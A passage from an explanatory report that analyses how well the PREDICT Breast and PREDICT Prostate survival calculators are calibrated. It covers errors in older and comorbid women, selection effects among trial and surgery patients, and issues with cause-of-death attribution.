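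Good ranking is also weak evidence that the weights are right, because doubling every weight would make the predictions far too extreme without changing the AUC. A calibration slope for each racial group would detect this, but Hsiao and colleagues report only ratios and AUCs by race. Lundgren and colleagues make the same argument for changing the baseline in young women, although their curves suggest that the predictions are too spread out. Predictions were accurate for women with a risk below about 20% and too high for many above it. Lowering the baseline for all young women would make the accurate predictions too low.

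A separate baseline for each racial group would make race an input to PREDICT, as it already is in some prostate biopsy calculators. These baselines would also include the effects of whatever causes the difference in death rates, even causes that vary from one Black woman to another. Other illnesses may be one such cause, since the model has no input for them and its largest errors for Black women are in deaths from causes other than breast cancer.

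Differences in treatment may also contribute to the gap. SEER does not record hormone therapy, so Hsiao and colleagues assumed that every woman with an ER-positive tumour received it. If many Black women did not, the model would have predicted too few of their deaths even with an accurate baseline. Missing hormone therapy multiplies the breast cancer death rate by about 1.5, so around two thirds of Black women with ER-positive tumours would have had to go without it to explain the whole gap. A smaller share could explain part of it. Raising the baseline to close the whole gap would then overstate the risk for Black women whether or not they take the drug, because PREDICT already predicts a higher risk when a doctor enters no hormone therapy.

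## PREDICT Breast in women over 70: age and comorbidity

PREDICT does not take other illnesses into account, which matters most for older women because most of their deaths are from causes other than breast cancer. *Refining individualised medicine in older patients with breast cancer* (de Boer, 2022) followed 7,511 Dutch women aged 70 or over after surgery. Within five years, 7.0% had died after the cancer spread to distant organs, and another 19.3% had died without such a spread. The study counts the second group as deaths from other causes because the Dutch registry does not record cause of death. The women's health varied widely, as about 29% had no other illness, 40% had high blood pressure, 16% had diabetes without organ damage and 2% had dementia.

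### Version 3.1 in 11,041 Dutch women

Wolbink, van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues in Leiden tested the current public version of PREDICT on 11,041 women aged 70 or over (*PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer*, 2026). All had surgery for stage I to III cancer diagnosed between 2005 and 2009, and their median age was 75.8. About half had hormone therapy, half had radiotherapy and only 2.1% had chemotherapy.

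The model ranked these women reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.75 at five years and 0.76 at ten, but it overestimated their survival. Predicted survival was 81.6% at five years and 60.3% at ten, while observed survival was 74.4% and 48.2%, which is 7.2 and 12.1 percentage points lower. Per 100 women, 25.6 died within five years compared with 18.4 expected, an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 1.39. Within ten years, 51.8 died compared with 39.7 expected, a ratio of 1.30.

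The AUC did not show this problem. *External validation of PREDICT Breast v3.1 for overall survival in international cohorts* reports an AUC of 0.75 for Dutch women of all ages, among whom the model underestimated deaths only slightly.

The error varied greatly by age and even more by comorbidity. The O/E ratios below are calculated from the survival figures, and the differences from unrounded data.

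| Group | Women | Predicted 5-year survival (%) | Observed (%) | Difference (points) | O/E, deaths by 5 years | Difference at 10 years (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 70–74 | 4,899 | 89.5 | 86.0 | 3.5 | 1.33 | 7.7 |
| Aged 75–79 | 2,629 | 81.8 | 74.5 | 7.3 | 1.40 | 13.3 |
| Aged 80–84 | 2,322 | 74.3 | 64.0 | 10.4 | 1.40 | 17.6 |
| Aged 85 or over | 1,191 | 62.6 | 46.7 | 15.9 | 1.43 | 16.5 |
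| No other illness | 1,596 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 2.1 |
| 1 other illness | 1,730 | 82.1 | 75.4 | 6.6 | 1.37 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 1,261 | 81.0 | 72.3 | 8.7 | 1.46 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 620 | 80.3 | 66.3 | 14.0 | 1.71 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 204 | 78.5 | 56.4 | 22.1 | 2.03 | 24.9 |
| 5 or more | 97 | 77.5 | 43.3 | 34.2 | 2.52 | 41.5 |
| Illnesses unknown | 5,533 | 81.3 | 74.3 | 7.0 | 1.37 | 12.3 |

In percentage points, the five-year error is more than four times as large in the oldest women as in the youngest. Much of the increase occurs because older women are more likely to die, so the same proportional error is more percentage points. The O/E ratio rises only from 1.33 to 1.43. However, a ratio of risks is compressed toward 1 as the risks approach 100%, so cumulative hazards give a fairer comparison. The observed cumulative hazard was 1.36 times the predicted one in the youngest group and 1.63 times in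 the oldest.

The same hazard ratio ranges from 1.06 to about 3.3 across the comorbidity groups. Predicted survival falls only from 83.7% to 77.5%, while observed survival falls from 82.8% to 43.3%. The group with five or more illnesses has only 97 women, and the interval around its 34.2-point error is 24.4 to 44.1, but the trend across the groups with fewer illnesses is consistent.

Most tumour features made less difference. The five-year error was 6.3 points for grade 1, 6.6 for grade 2 and 8.9 for grade 3. It was 5.7 points for women with clear lymph nodes and 10.2 for those with four or more affected. For ER-negative tumours it was 6.3 points, and for ER-positive ones 7.3. By ten years the order by grade had reversed, with 13.3 points for grade 1 and 10.5 for grade 3. The error rose more steeply with tumour size, from 1.7 points for tumours up to 10 mm to 12.2 for those over 30 mm. Size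 may partly reflect age, since Dutch screening stops at 75 and women past that age find their tumours later.

### How PREDICT estimates deaths from other causes

The English registry behind version 3 held no data on comorbidity. Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah (2024), in *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model*, therefore estimated deaths from other causes from age and year of diagnosis, with adjustments for the harms of treatment. Their index for these deaths is

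MI = 4.21x³ − 31.4x³ × ln(x) − 0.021 × (year − 2000), where x = (age − 24)/100

For a woman of 76 diagnosed in 2007, MI is 3.33. The cumulative baseline hazard at five years is 0.0040, so her chance of dying of another cause by then is 1 − exp(−0.0040 × e^3.33), or about 10.5%. Her ten-year risk is about 30%. PREDICT starts from these figures for every woman of 76 diagnosed that year, regardless of her fitness or whether she has dementia. In de Boer's cohort, women with dementia died of other causes at about four times the rate of women of the same age without it.

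Grootes and colleagues acknowledge that PREDICT leaves out comorbidity, and expected this to reduce discrimination without affecting calibration. They are right about calibration on average in a population with the same mix of healthy and ill women as the original one, but not for healthy and ill women separately. Leaving out comorbidity also reduces discrimination only slightly. In de Boer's data, a model using age alone had a c-statistic of 0.62 for other-cause deaths, and adding a count of each woman's illnesses raised it to 0.64.

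The review *Communicating prognosis to women with early breast cancer* (Mühlbauer, Berger-Höger and colleagues, 2019) includes a test of PREDICT version 2 on 2,012 Dutch women aged 65 or over, diagnosed between 1997 and 2004. The model underestimated five-year survival by 3.7 percentage points for women with no other illness. For women with four or more, it overestimated survival by 11.8 points at five years and 20.7 points at ten. A model that leaves out comorbidity should make opposite errors like these. They largely cancelled out across the whole group, for which Wolbink and colleagues cite O/E ratios of 1.07 at five years and 1.12 at ten.

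Version 3.1, by contrast, was about right for the healthiest women and too optimistic for all the others. Leaving out comorbidity cannot produce this pattern on its own. De Boer found that, compared with women of the same age who had no other illness, women with one died of other causes at 1.42 times the rate, women with two at 1.73 times, and women with three or more at 2.45 times. With the mix of illnesses in the Leiden data, the average woman's rate is about 1.5 times a healthy woman's. A model that was right on average would therefore overstate a healthy woman's rate by about half. Version 3.1 did not, so its rate of death from other causes is probably about a third too low for older Dutch women as a whole.

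In another Leiden analysis, Wolbink and colleagues looked only at women with no recorded illness. The errors shrank at every age, and most of the increase with age disappeared. They conclude that competing mortality from other illnesses is the main source of the errors. The result suggests that the error grows with age largely because older women have more illnesses. But selecting the healthiest 29% raises observed survival at every age, so a model whose baseline mortality was too low for everyone would also look accurate in that group. Adding comorbidity as an input would spread the predictions correctly, but if the average prediction stayed the same, the tool would still overestimate survival by 7.2 percentage points overall.

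Several features of version 3 could have lowered the baseline. Even in the English validation registries, it predicted about 10% too few deaths from other causes. The developers also left out women over 85, a group in which the Leiden error was largest. The term for year of diagnosis may also contribute. For each later year, it lowers the death rate from breast cancer by nearly 5% and from other causes by 2%, at every age. Wolbink and colleagues cite evidence that relative survival among Dutch women aged 75 or over has been stable for two decades. If so, the model assumes an improvement for older women that mostly occurred in younger ones. Version 2.2 has no such term, and Vreven and colleagues found it more accurate than version 3.1 for most women over 75. For those with stage II, ER-positive, HER2-negative tumours, version 2.2 overestimated ten-year survival by 8.8 percentage points and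 version 3.1 by 12.2.

### Women who had radiotherapy and women who did not

The Leiden results also differ sharply by treatment. PREDICT overestimated five-year survival by 3.1 points among women who had radiotherapy (83.9% predicted, 80.8% observed) and by 11.2 points among those who did not (79.2% predicted, 67.9% observed).

The most likely reason for the 12.9-point difference in survival is that doctors gave radiotherapy mainly to fitter women. The treatment involves repeated hospital visits and makes little sense for someone who will probably die of heart failure within two years. A larger treatment effect than PREDICT assumes is unlikely to explain the difference, because radiotherapy could prevent only deaths from breast cancer, and just 7.0% of all women in de Boer's cohort died after a distant recurrence within five years.

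The pattern is the same for chemotherapy, with an error of 2.1 points among women who had it, but there were only 228 of them and the interval includes zero. The pattern is reversed for hormone therapy, with an error of 8.4 points in treated women and 6.0 in untreated women. Hormone therapy is a daily tablet that frail women can take, and Dutch guidelines at the time advised against it for small, low-grade tumours, so the untreated group included many women with a good prognosis.

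Fitness therefore affects PREDICT's accuracy through the treatment entries, even though it is not an input. When a doctor leaves radiotherapy out of the calculation because the patient is frail, the five-year survival forecast is on average more than 11 percentage points too high. PREDICT lowers her predicted survival slightly for the missing treatment but does not adjust for her frailty.

### What the error does to a treatment decision

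If a woman has a 20% risk of dying of breast cancer within ten years, PREDICT's factor of 0.78 for standard chemotherapy raises her chance of not dying of it from 0.80 to 0.80^0.78 = 0.84. How much this adds to her overall survival depends on her chance of not dying of other causes in that time.

| Chance of not dying of other causes | Alive at 10 years without chemotherapy | Alive with chemotherapy | Gain (points) | Gain if chemotherapy also multiplies the other-cause death rate by 1.2 (points) |
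| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 64.0% | 67.2% | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 32.0% | 33.6% | 1.6 | −4.0 |

Dutch guidelines use a gain of 3 percentage points in ten-year survival as the threshold for offering drug treatment after surgery. Counting only the benefit, the first woman is just above this threshold and the second is far below it. The last column adds the harm that version 3 assigns to chemotherapy, and with that harm included, the treatment shortens the second woman's life on average. The factor of 1.2 is uncertain at this age because Grootes and colleagues applied one relative harm to every regimen and trials have included few older women. Still, the factor multiplies a death rate that is already high and rises with comorbidity, so the absolute harm must rise too.

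In the Leiden data, PREDICT estimated ten-year survival at 57.8% for women with three other illnesses, but 34.2% survived. If 20% of them would have died of breast cancer in the absence of other causes of death, PREDICT's estimate implies a 72% chance of surviving those other causes, when the actual chance was 43%. The tool would have shown a gain from chemotherapy of 2.9 percentage points, before counting harms, instead of 1.7.

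Few of these Dutch women were candidates for chemotherapy, since national guidelines discouraged it after 70, but about half had hormone therapy. The hormone therapy factor of 0.68 would give the two women in the table gains of 4.7 and 2.4 points, so an accurate estimate could change the decision about hormone therapy too.

A unit that uses only breast cancer deaths, as the Cambridge Breast Unit does, would see the same figure for both women, a 4-point fall in the risk of dying of breast cancer. The comorbidity error doesn't change this figure, but it means the figure no longer shows what the patient would gain.

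This assumes that PREDICT's error is in predicting deaths from other causes. Wolbink and colleagues infer this from the model's accuracy in healthy women, because they had no cause-of-death data from the registry. If the model also predicted too few breast cancer deaths, it would understate the benefit of drugs for some women and overstate it for others.

### How well the Leiden finding holds up

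Comorbidity was unknown for half the women, which weakens the evidence for the gradient by number of illnesses but not for the overall error, since that does not depend on those records. Women with and without records also had almost the same predicted and observed survival. De Boer explains that only one of the nine Dutch registry regions recorded other illnesses until 2006, and that researchers later collected them from all nine for women diagnosed from 2007 to 2009. Whether a woman's illnesses were recorded therefore depended largely on where and when she was diagnosed, and less on how ill she was.

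The registry did not record smoking, so Wolbink and colleagues entered every woman as a non-smoker. Entering all of them as smokers reduced the error to 5.1 points at five years and 7.9 at ten. They cite national figures in which 12.2% of people aged 65 to 74 and 6.5% of those 75 or over smoke. At those rates, entering smoking accurately would reduce the five-year error by about 0.2 points.

They also assumed that every cancer was diagnosed through symptoms. This is a poor assumption for the women under 75, whom the screening programme still invited, and it makes PREDICT's error smaller because the model gives screen-detected tumours a better prognosis. Entering every tumour as screen-detected increased the five-year error from 7.2 to 8.8 points, so the true figure probably lies between the two. Assuming stronger chemotherapy made no difference because so few women had any.

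The women were diagnosed between 2005 and 2009. Wolbink and colleagues argue that little has changed since for patients of this age, noting that the life expectancy of a 76-year-old Dutch woman rose only from 11.74 years in that period to 12.15 in 2022. Five extra months of life expectancy would not close a 12-point gap. The year used in the calculation could also matter. If the tool treats a woman diagnosed in 2007 as a patient of 2017, it lowers her death rate from breast cancer by almost 40% and from other causes by 19%, and this mismatch would explain part of the measured error.

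The finding may not apply outside the Netherlands. Vreven and colleagues' similar result for women over 75 is not independent confirmation, because their patients come from the same Dutch registry and overlapping years. *Insights into the performance of PREDICT tool* found the opposite error among women over 75 at the hospital in Wenzhou, China, where version 3.0 predicted five-year survival 9.0 points too low. That cohort included only surgical patients from one hospital, so it may have had fewer frail women than a national registry.

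### Why trial patients lived longer than predicted

The clearest evidence that the error depends on who is in the cohort comes from Italy. In *Validation of PREDICT tool v2.2 in patients with early-stage breast cancer*, Borea, Blondeaux and colleagues (2026) applied version 2.2 to 6,205 women who had joined five randomised trials between 1992 and 2012. The model underestimated survival, predicting 87.1% at five years (observed 93.0%) and 73.8% at ten (observed 82.1%). It also ranked these women's risk poorly, with an AUC of 0.66 at five years and 0.64 at ten.

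The underestimate was largest in the older women:

| Age | Women | Underestimate of survival at 5 years (points) | At 10 years (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 or under | 591 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 41–64 | 4,044 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 65 or over | 1,570 | 7.9 | 12.3 |

The ten-year figures need caution. Borea and colleagues also report that observed deaths by ten years were 93% of those expected, but the survival figures imply 68% (17.9 deaths per 100 women against 26.2 predicted). At five years, the reported figure of 60% agrees much better with the survival results.

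Trials often exclude people with serious illnesses, advanced age or poor general health. This has little effect at 45, when few women would have died of other causes anyway, but at 75 it removes many of the women who would have died soonest. PREDICT assigns older trial participants the average risk of death from other causes for women their age. Because these participants were selected for better health, this overestimates their risk, the reverse of the Leiden error. Borea and colleagues suggest that selection makes survival in trials better than in ordinary practice.

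The two studies also used different versions of the tool, which explains part of the contrast. In the English validation registries where version 3.0 predicted too few deaths from other causes, version 2.2 predicted 19% to 34% too many at ten years. But results also differed within version 2.2, which overestimated survival for most groups of Dutch registry patients over 75 and underestimated it for Italian trial patients aged 65 or over. Since the tool was identical, this difference must come from the patients, their care or their countries. The most plausible explanation is the selection of healthier patients for the trial, although the two age ranges do not match exactly.

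Selecting healthy older women explains only part of the better-than-predicted survival in the Italian results. Women under 65 also survived better than predicted, by about 5 percentage points at five years. Comorbidity cannot explain much of that, but closer monitoring and better treatment in trials probably can. The gap at five years was about 3 points larger in the older women, which roughly measures the effect of selecting healthy ones.

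A good result in trial patients would therefore be little evidence that PREDICT suits an 80-year-old in a general clinic. The Italian result shows that the tool is too pessimistic for older women healthy enough to join a trial, but it doesn't show this for older women in general.

### Tools that count other illnesses

Including comorbidity in a model does not by itself make its predictions accurate. Adjuvant! Online, an American calculator that went offline at the end of 2015, asked doctors to rate a patient's other illnesses. Mühlbauer and colleagues describe a test of the calculator on the same 2,012 older Dutch women used to test version 2 of PREDICT. With every woman entered as "average for age", the calculator overestimated ten-year survival by 9.8 percentage points. When an expert panel set the ratings from each woman's illnesses, the calculator underestimated survival by 17.1 points.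 De Boer suggests that vague categories such as "minor problems", which the site did not define, may have contributed.

PORTRET is a Dutch calculator for women aged 65 or over. Its full model predicts five-year recurrence, death from any cause and death without recurrence from 13 predictors, including the number of other illnesses, dementia, difficulty walking, and the use of five or more medicines. Van der Plas-Krijgsman, Giardiello and colleagues (2021) built it from the records of 2,744 women from the south-west of the Netherlands, as described in *Development and validation of the PORTRET tool to predict recurrence*. The national registry lacked several of the predictors, so the team tested a reduced model with seven predictors on 13,631 women aged 70 or over, diagnosed from 2005 to 2009. The Leiden test of PREDICT used the same registry, ages and years, which allows an unusually direct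 comparison.

| | PORTRET, reduced model | PREDICT 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC, death within 5 years | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| O/E, death within 5 years | 1.04 | 1.39 |

The paper gives the PORTRET ratio of expected to observed deaths as 0.96, so the calculator predicted slightly too few. Wolbink and colleagues quote the 0.96 as if it were observed over expected. The two tools ranked women almost equally well and differed only in calibration.

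PORTRET's advantage may come from accounting for other illnesses, from using a baseline estimated from Dutch women, or both, and the published figures do not separate these effects. The Dutch baseline alone would be enough to make its predicted total accurate. Removing the illness count and the other frailty measures from the full model lowered its AUC for overall mortality from 0.77 to 0.75, but the change in calibration among women with several illnesses would be more informative. For women aged 80 and over, the team checked only ranking, and the AUC fell to 0.68.

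PORTRET also has weaknesses. It predicted 13% too many deaths without recurrence, which would make it understate the benefit of treatment. Comorbidity was missing for about half the women in the test, as in the Leiden study. It predicts only five years ahead, whereas guidelines weigh benefits over ten. Several of its developers are authors of the PREDICT study, and Wolbink is supported by a grant to put PORTRET into practice. None of this changes the registry figures, but a test of both tools by an unconnected team in another country would be stronger evidence than either paper. The calculator is already public on the website of Evidencio, a company that hosts medical prediction models.

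PREDICT is one of many models that leave out these factors. *Prediction models for overall survival and all cause mortality*, a systematic review of 250 models for people with cancer aged 65 or over, found that 138 (55%) used no information on comorbidity, nutrition, cognition or similar aspects of older patients' health. It rated all 250 as having a high risk of bias.

PREDICT's developers have since written versions 4.0 and 4.1.1. When Wolbink and colleagues published their study in August 2026, neither version was publicly available or included comorbidity. The developers could add an illness count to the equation for deaths from other causes without changing the equation for breast cancer deaths. They would also have to reset the baseline, and they would need data that the English cancer registry does not hold.

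## PREDICT Prostate: comorbidity and treatment groups

PREDICT Prostate has an input for other illnesses, which PREDICT Breast lacks. It is a free online tool for men with prostate cancer that has not spread, and is endorsed by NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. These men can often reasonably choose either conservative management or radical treatment. Conservative management can mean active surveillance, in which doctors repeat PSA tests and biopsies and treat the cancer if it progresses. It can also mean watchful waiting, which mostly suits older or frailer men, and in which doctors treat symptoms if any appear. Radical treatment aims to cure the cancer by removing the prostate (prostatectomy) or by radiotherapy, and can leave a man incontinent or impotent. Many prostate tumours grow so slowly that treatment helps only men who would otherwise live long enough to die of the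 cancer, so the advice depends on predicting other deaths as well as cancer deaths.

### Two equations and one yes-or-no question about health

Thurtle, Greenberg and colleagues (2019) describe the tool in *Individual prognosis at diagnosis in nonmetastatic prostate cancer*. A doctor enters the man's age, PSA level, grade group (1 to 5), tumour stage (T1 to T4), treatment and comorbidity, and can also enter the share of biopsy samples that contain cancer.

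PREDICT Prostate has one equation for death from prostate cancer and another for death from other causes. In the first, grade group 5 multiplies the death rate by 3.93 compared with grade group 1, and stage T4 multiplies it by 1.88 compared with T1. Radical treatment, whether surgery or radiotherapy, multiplies it by 0.50. The second equation has only two inputs, age and comorbidity. Each extra year of age multiplies the death rate from other causes by 1.13, and comorbidity multiplies it by 1.89, about the same as adding five years to the man's age.

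PREDICT Prostate records comorbidity as "yes" or "no". The entry is "yes" only if a man has a Charlson score of 1 or more and went into hospital in the two years before his diagnosis. The Charlson index gives points for serious illnesses such as heart failure, diabetes and dementia. A man whose diabetes is managed by his family doctor, without a hospital stay, is entered as "no", and heavy smoking does not count. A man with one mild qualifying illness gets the same multiplier as a man with three severe ones.

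As in PREDICT Breast, each equation gives the risk of dying of one cause by year t if nothing else could kill the man. With P_C for prostate cancer and P_O for all other causes, his risk of dying of anything is R = 1 − (1 − P_C) × (1 − P_O). PREDICT Prostate then divides R between the two causes:

R_C = R × P_C / (P_C + P_O)

R_C is his risk of dying of prostate cancer when other causes may kill him first.

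In one published example, a 72-year-old man with a comorbidity has a 19.6% risk of dying of prostate cancer within 15 years under conservative management. Radical treatment lowers this risk to 11.1%, but raises his chance of being alive by only 3.8 percentage points because he has a high risk of dying of other causes.

### Development in England and a test in Singapore

The developers used records of 10,089 men diagnosed in eastern England from 2000 to 2010, after leaving out a third of the eligible men because of missing data. They fitted the model on 7,063 men and tested it on the other 3,026. In the test group, the c-index over 15 years was 0.84 for prostate cancer death and 0.77 for death from any cause. The model predicted 1,165 deaths, and 1,166 occurred.

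The model's prediction of total deaths was accurate only because two errors nearly cancelled. It predicted 413 prostate cancer deaths where 360 occurred (O/E ratio 0.87) and 751 deaths from other causes where 806 occurred (O/E ratio 1.07).

A second test used 2,546 men from a hospital in Singapore. The c-index for prostate cancer death over 15 years was 0.82, or 0.84 with biopsy information added. The model predicted 391 deaths in total and 400 occurred, but this time it predicted too few deaths from prostate cancer (112 predicted, 127 observed). The Singapore data did not include comorbidity, so the developers gave every man the English average, and the test could not evaluate the comorbidity input. Median follow-up was only 5.1 years, which is short for prostate cancer.

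### The Swedish validation

*Comparative performance and external validation of the multivariable PREDICT Prostate tool* (Thurtle, Bratt et al., 2020) reports the largest test, on 69,206 men in a national Swedish database who were diagnosed between 2000 and 2010. The study excluded 17% of eligible men because of missing data. The c-index was 0.85 for prostate cancer death and 0.79 for death from any cause. The model predicted 25,925 deaths and 25,849 occurred, an O/E ratio of 0.997, but it again predicted too many prostate cancer deaths (O/E 0.90) and too few deaths from other causes (O/E 1.06).

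The paper also compares predicted with observed deaths in each treatment group, and its abstract describes calibration in these groups as good. The paper gives each difference as a percentage of all the men in the group. The table below adds O/E ratios, calculated from the same death counts.

| Group | Men | Prostate cancer deaths, predicted / observed | O/E | Other deaths, predicted / observed | O/E | All deaths, predicted / observed | O/E | Published gap, all deaths |
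| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active surveillance | 6,224 | 191 / 195 | 1.02 | 940 / 850 | 0.90 | 1,131 / 1,045 | 0.92 | 1.38% |
| Watchful waiting | 2,745 | 198 / 239 | 1.21 | 915 / 942 | 1.03 | 1,112 / 1,181 | 1.06 | 2.51% |
| Other conservative | 11,415 | 1,373 / 1,358 | 0.99 | 4,535 / 4,906 | 1.08 | 5,908 / 6,264 | 1.06 | 3.12% |
| Prostatectomy | 20,936 | 703 / 550 | 0.78 | 2,403 / 1,919 | 0.80 | 3,107 / 2,469 | 0.79 | 3.05% |
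| Radiotherapy | 8,953 | 560 / 737 | 1.32 | 1,594 / 1,591 | 1.00 | 2,155 / 2,318 | 1.08 | 2.18% |
| Hormone therapy alone | 15,980 | 5,798 / 4,809 | 0.83 | 5,993 / 7,215 | 1.20 | 11,792 / 12,024 | 1.02 | 1.45% |

After prostatectomy, the model predicted 638 more deaths than occurred. That is 3.05% of all 20,936 men, which is the published figure, but 26% of the 2,469 deaths that occurred. The published figure is useful as the average error in a man's risk. These men had a predicted risk of 14.8% and an actual risk of 11.8% over the follow-up. But when deaths are rare, this error can be small even if the model is bad. A model that predicted no prostate cancer deaths among the surgery patients would be off by only 2.6% on this measure. Differences between groups are also harder to see with this measure. The published gap is slightly larger for men under "other conservative" management than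 for surgery patients, but the error is 6% of deaths in the first group and 26% in the second.

Men in the hormone therapy group were treated only with drugs that block male hormones. For them, the model predicted 989 too many deaths from prostate cancer (21%) and 1,222 too few from other causes (17%), so the errors nearly cancelled. Almost half of all deaths in the table were in this group, so this cancellation is a large part of why the overall total looks accurate. The rest of that accuracy also comes from cancellation, because the model predicted 724 too many deaths among men who had surgery or active surveillance and 820 too few in the other four groups.

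The radiotherapy row contains errors. Its prostate cancer and other deaths add up to 2,328, not the printed 2,318, and two of its percentages do not match its counts. It also covers only 8,953 men, but the paper's cohort description lists 11,906 who had radiotherapy. The O/E ratio for all deaths is 1.08 with either death count, but the missing men could change it. Subtracting the other five rows from the overall totals leaves 2,866 observed and 2,875 predicted deaths for the whole radiotherapy group, which would put its O/E ratio close to 1. This check is rough because it assumes that the totals and the table cover the same follow-up.

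### Why surgery patients lived longer than predicted

The simplest explanation for the 0.80 ratio in other deaths is that surgeons choose healthier men and the comorbidity input is too crude to capture the difference. About 90% of the Swedish men counted as having no comorbidity, a group that includes both marathon runners and men with untreated high blood pressure. For example, if half of them have a 12% risk of dying of another cause and half have 28%, the model predicts 20% for everyone. If surgeons operate on three of the fitter men for every less fit one, 16% of the surgery patients die of other causes, which gives an O/E ratio of 0.80.

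An American study, *Successful external validation of a model to predict other cause mortality* (Kent, Penson and colleagues, 2016), gives independent evidence of this selection. It compared almost 10,000 prostatectomy patients with American life tables and found that they died of causes other than prostate cancer at about the rate of men three years younger. Using PREDICT Prostate's own weight for age, the Swedish surgery patients died of other causes at the rate of men about two years younger. The two estimates are similar, although they use different reference populations.

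Doctors also consider age when choosing treatment. Justice, Tate and colleagues (2024), in *Adaption and National Validation of a Tool for Predicting Mortality*, estimated the risk of death from other causes for 107,370 American veterans with prostate cancer. A UroToday commentary under the same title, by two of the study's authors, adds that younger men with a poor prognosis were much more likely to have surgery than older men with an excellent one. *Potential gains from radical treatment of men with prostate cancer* (2025) found that age influenced the choice of treatment more than life expectancy did among 32,196 men in Sweden. Age by itself cannot cause the error, because PREDICT Prostate already accounts for it. But some selection on health among men of the same age is enough to cause it, and a two-year difference does not require much selection.

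Better general health does not explain why surgery patients also had fewer prostate cancer deaths than predicted (0.78). If anything, it would increase those deaths, because men who avoid dying of other causes have longer to die of the cancer. Surgeons may have chosen men with less extensive tumours within each grade and stage. The Swedish register did not split stage T2 into its subcategories, and only 44,163 of the men had biopsy counts on record. The missing counts matter because, in the tool's optional biopsy entry, men with cancer in at least half of their samples have about 3.3 times the prostate cancer death rate of the others.

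The model's single multiplier for radical treatment has the same weakness. For surgery and radiotherapy together, the model predicted 1,263 prostate cancer deaths in the table and 1,287 occurred, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 1.02. The ratio was 0.78 for surgery and 1.32 for radiotherapy. The developers combined the treatments because no adequate trial had shown a difference in survival between them. Devos and Joniau (2020), in *PREDICT Prostate, a useful tool*, accept this for low-risk and some intermediate-risk cancers but doubt it for high-risk ones.

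The Swedish men who had surgery did better than those who had radiotherapy, more likely because doctors sent men with more dangerous tumours to radiotherapy than because surgery works better. In ProtecT, a British trial that assigned men to treatments at random, the estimated prostate cancer death rate was 0.51 times the monitoring rate with radiotherapy and 0.63 times with surgery. This is the reverse of the Swedish order, although both estimates have very wide intervals.

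Selection may also affect the size of the benefit that the tool shows. PREDICT Breast takes its treatment effects from randomised trials, while PREDICT Prostate's factor of 0.50 comes from comparing men in the English registry who had radical treatment with men who did not. If the treated men already had better prospects, the factor is too favourable. The developers note that it is close to the trial results, which include 0.63 for surgery in both ProtecT and an American trial, PIVOT. But a factor of 0.50 halves the prostate cancer death rate, while 0.63 lowers it by 37%, so if 0.63 is right, the tool overstates the benefit by about a third. None of the trials was large enough to distinguish between the two values.

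Among men on hormone therapy alone, selection had the opposite effect. The English data gave this treatment a multiplier of 2.48 for prostate cancer death. The developers attribute this to doctors giving the drugs to men who were unfit for other treatments or whose cancer might already have spread undetected. The drugs themselves do not make the cancer more deadly. Such a multiplier reflects how doctors in one region chose patients, and it will be wrong wherever doctors choose differently. Hormone therapy alone was given to 31.5% of the English men and 23.1% of the Swedish men. The poor fitness of men on this treatment also explains why more of them died of other causes than the model predicted.

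Few doctors now prescribe hormone therapy alone for cancer that has not spread, so errors in this group matter little for today's patients. Errors in the surgery and surveillance groups matter more because the tool is meant for these men. For surgery patients, the average predicted risk of prostate cancer death was 3.4%, against 2.6% observed. With a factor of 0.50, the tool would estimate that surgery prevents roughly 3.4 deaths per 100 men, when the correct figure would be 2.6. The conservative management group also combines men with different prospects. Among men under active surveillance, 10% fewer died of other causes than the model predicted, while among those under watchful waiting, 21% more died of prostate cancer than predicted.

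### Cause of death and the choice of endpoint

Thurtle and colleagues attribute the model's overprediction of prostate cancer deaths in Sweden, and its matching underprediction of other deaths, to differences in how the two countries classify and record causes of death. They argue that death from any cause is the key outcome and is less ambiguous, and that the model predicts it very well. Recording is imperfect, as an earlier comparison found that Swedish death certificates agreed with medical records on the cause of death for 86% of men with prostate cancer.

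But the same pattern had already appeared in England, where the test patients came from the same registry as the patients used to build the model. The O/E ratios were 0.87 and 1.07 in England and 0.90 and 1.06 in Sweden, so a difference between countries cannot be the whole explanation. Such a difference also fits poorly with the results by treatment group. Outside the hormone therapy group, prostate cancer deaths in Sweden were 1.02 times the predicted number overall, but the ratios for the treatment groups ranged from 0.78 to 1.32. Errors on death certificates may be more common in old men with several illnesses, who made up much of the hormone therapy group, but they would not make surgery and radiotherapy patients differ so much.

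Part of the surplus may come from the tool's arithmetic. The formula for R_C divides the total risk between the two causes in proportion to the probabilities P_C and P_O, but if the two death rates stay in the same proportion over time, the exact division is in proportion to the cumulative hazards. That condition roughly held in the development data, where there were 0.46 prostate cancer deaths for every death from another cause at both 10 and 15 years. Converting hazards to probabilities shrinks a large hazard proportionally more than a small one, so the formula gives too large a share to the less common cause, which for most men is prostate cancer.

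The published example of the 72-year-old shows how much this can matter. His figures imply cumulative hazards of about 0.27 for prostate cancer and 1.07 for other causes, or probabilities of 24% and 66%, and a total risk of 74%. The tool's formula assigns 24/(24 + 66) of that total to prostate cancer, which is 19.6%. Dividing the total by hazards instead assigns it 0.27/(0.27 + 1.07), which is about 15%. Both methods give the same total risk and the same 3.8-point gain in survival from treatment. The error would be largest in men with a high risk of death from other causes, and in Sweden the mismatch was worst in the highest-risk fifths of the cohort.

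Death from any cause is easier to record, as Thurtle and colleagues say, but it is a weaker test of the advice because an accurate total can hide an exaggerated treatment benefit, as it did for White women with ER-negative tumours in the American test of PREDICT Breast. If the surplus of predicted prostate cancer deaths comes only from the formula for dividing deaths by cause, the displayed cancer risk is too high but the survival gain is unaffected. If the prostate cancer equation itself predicts too high a death rate, both are too high. Totals for all deaths cannot show which is the case.

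### Why ranking is worse inside treatment groups

| Men | c-index, prostate cancer death | c-index, any death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 69,206 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Conservative management | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Radical treatment | 0.78 | 0.67 |

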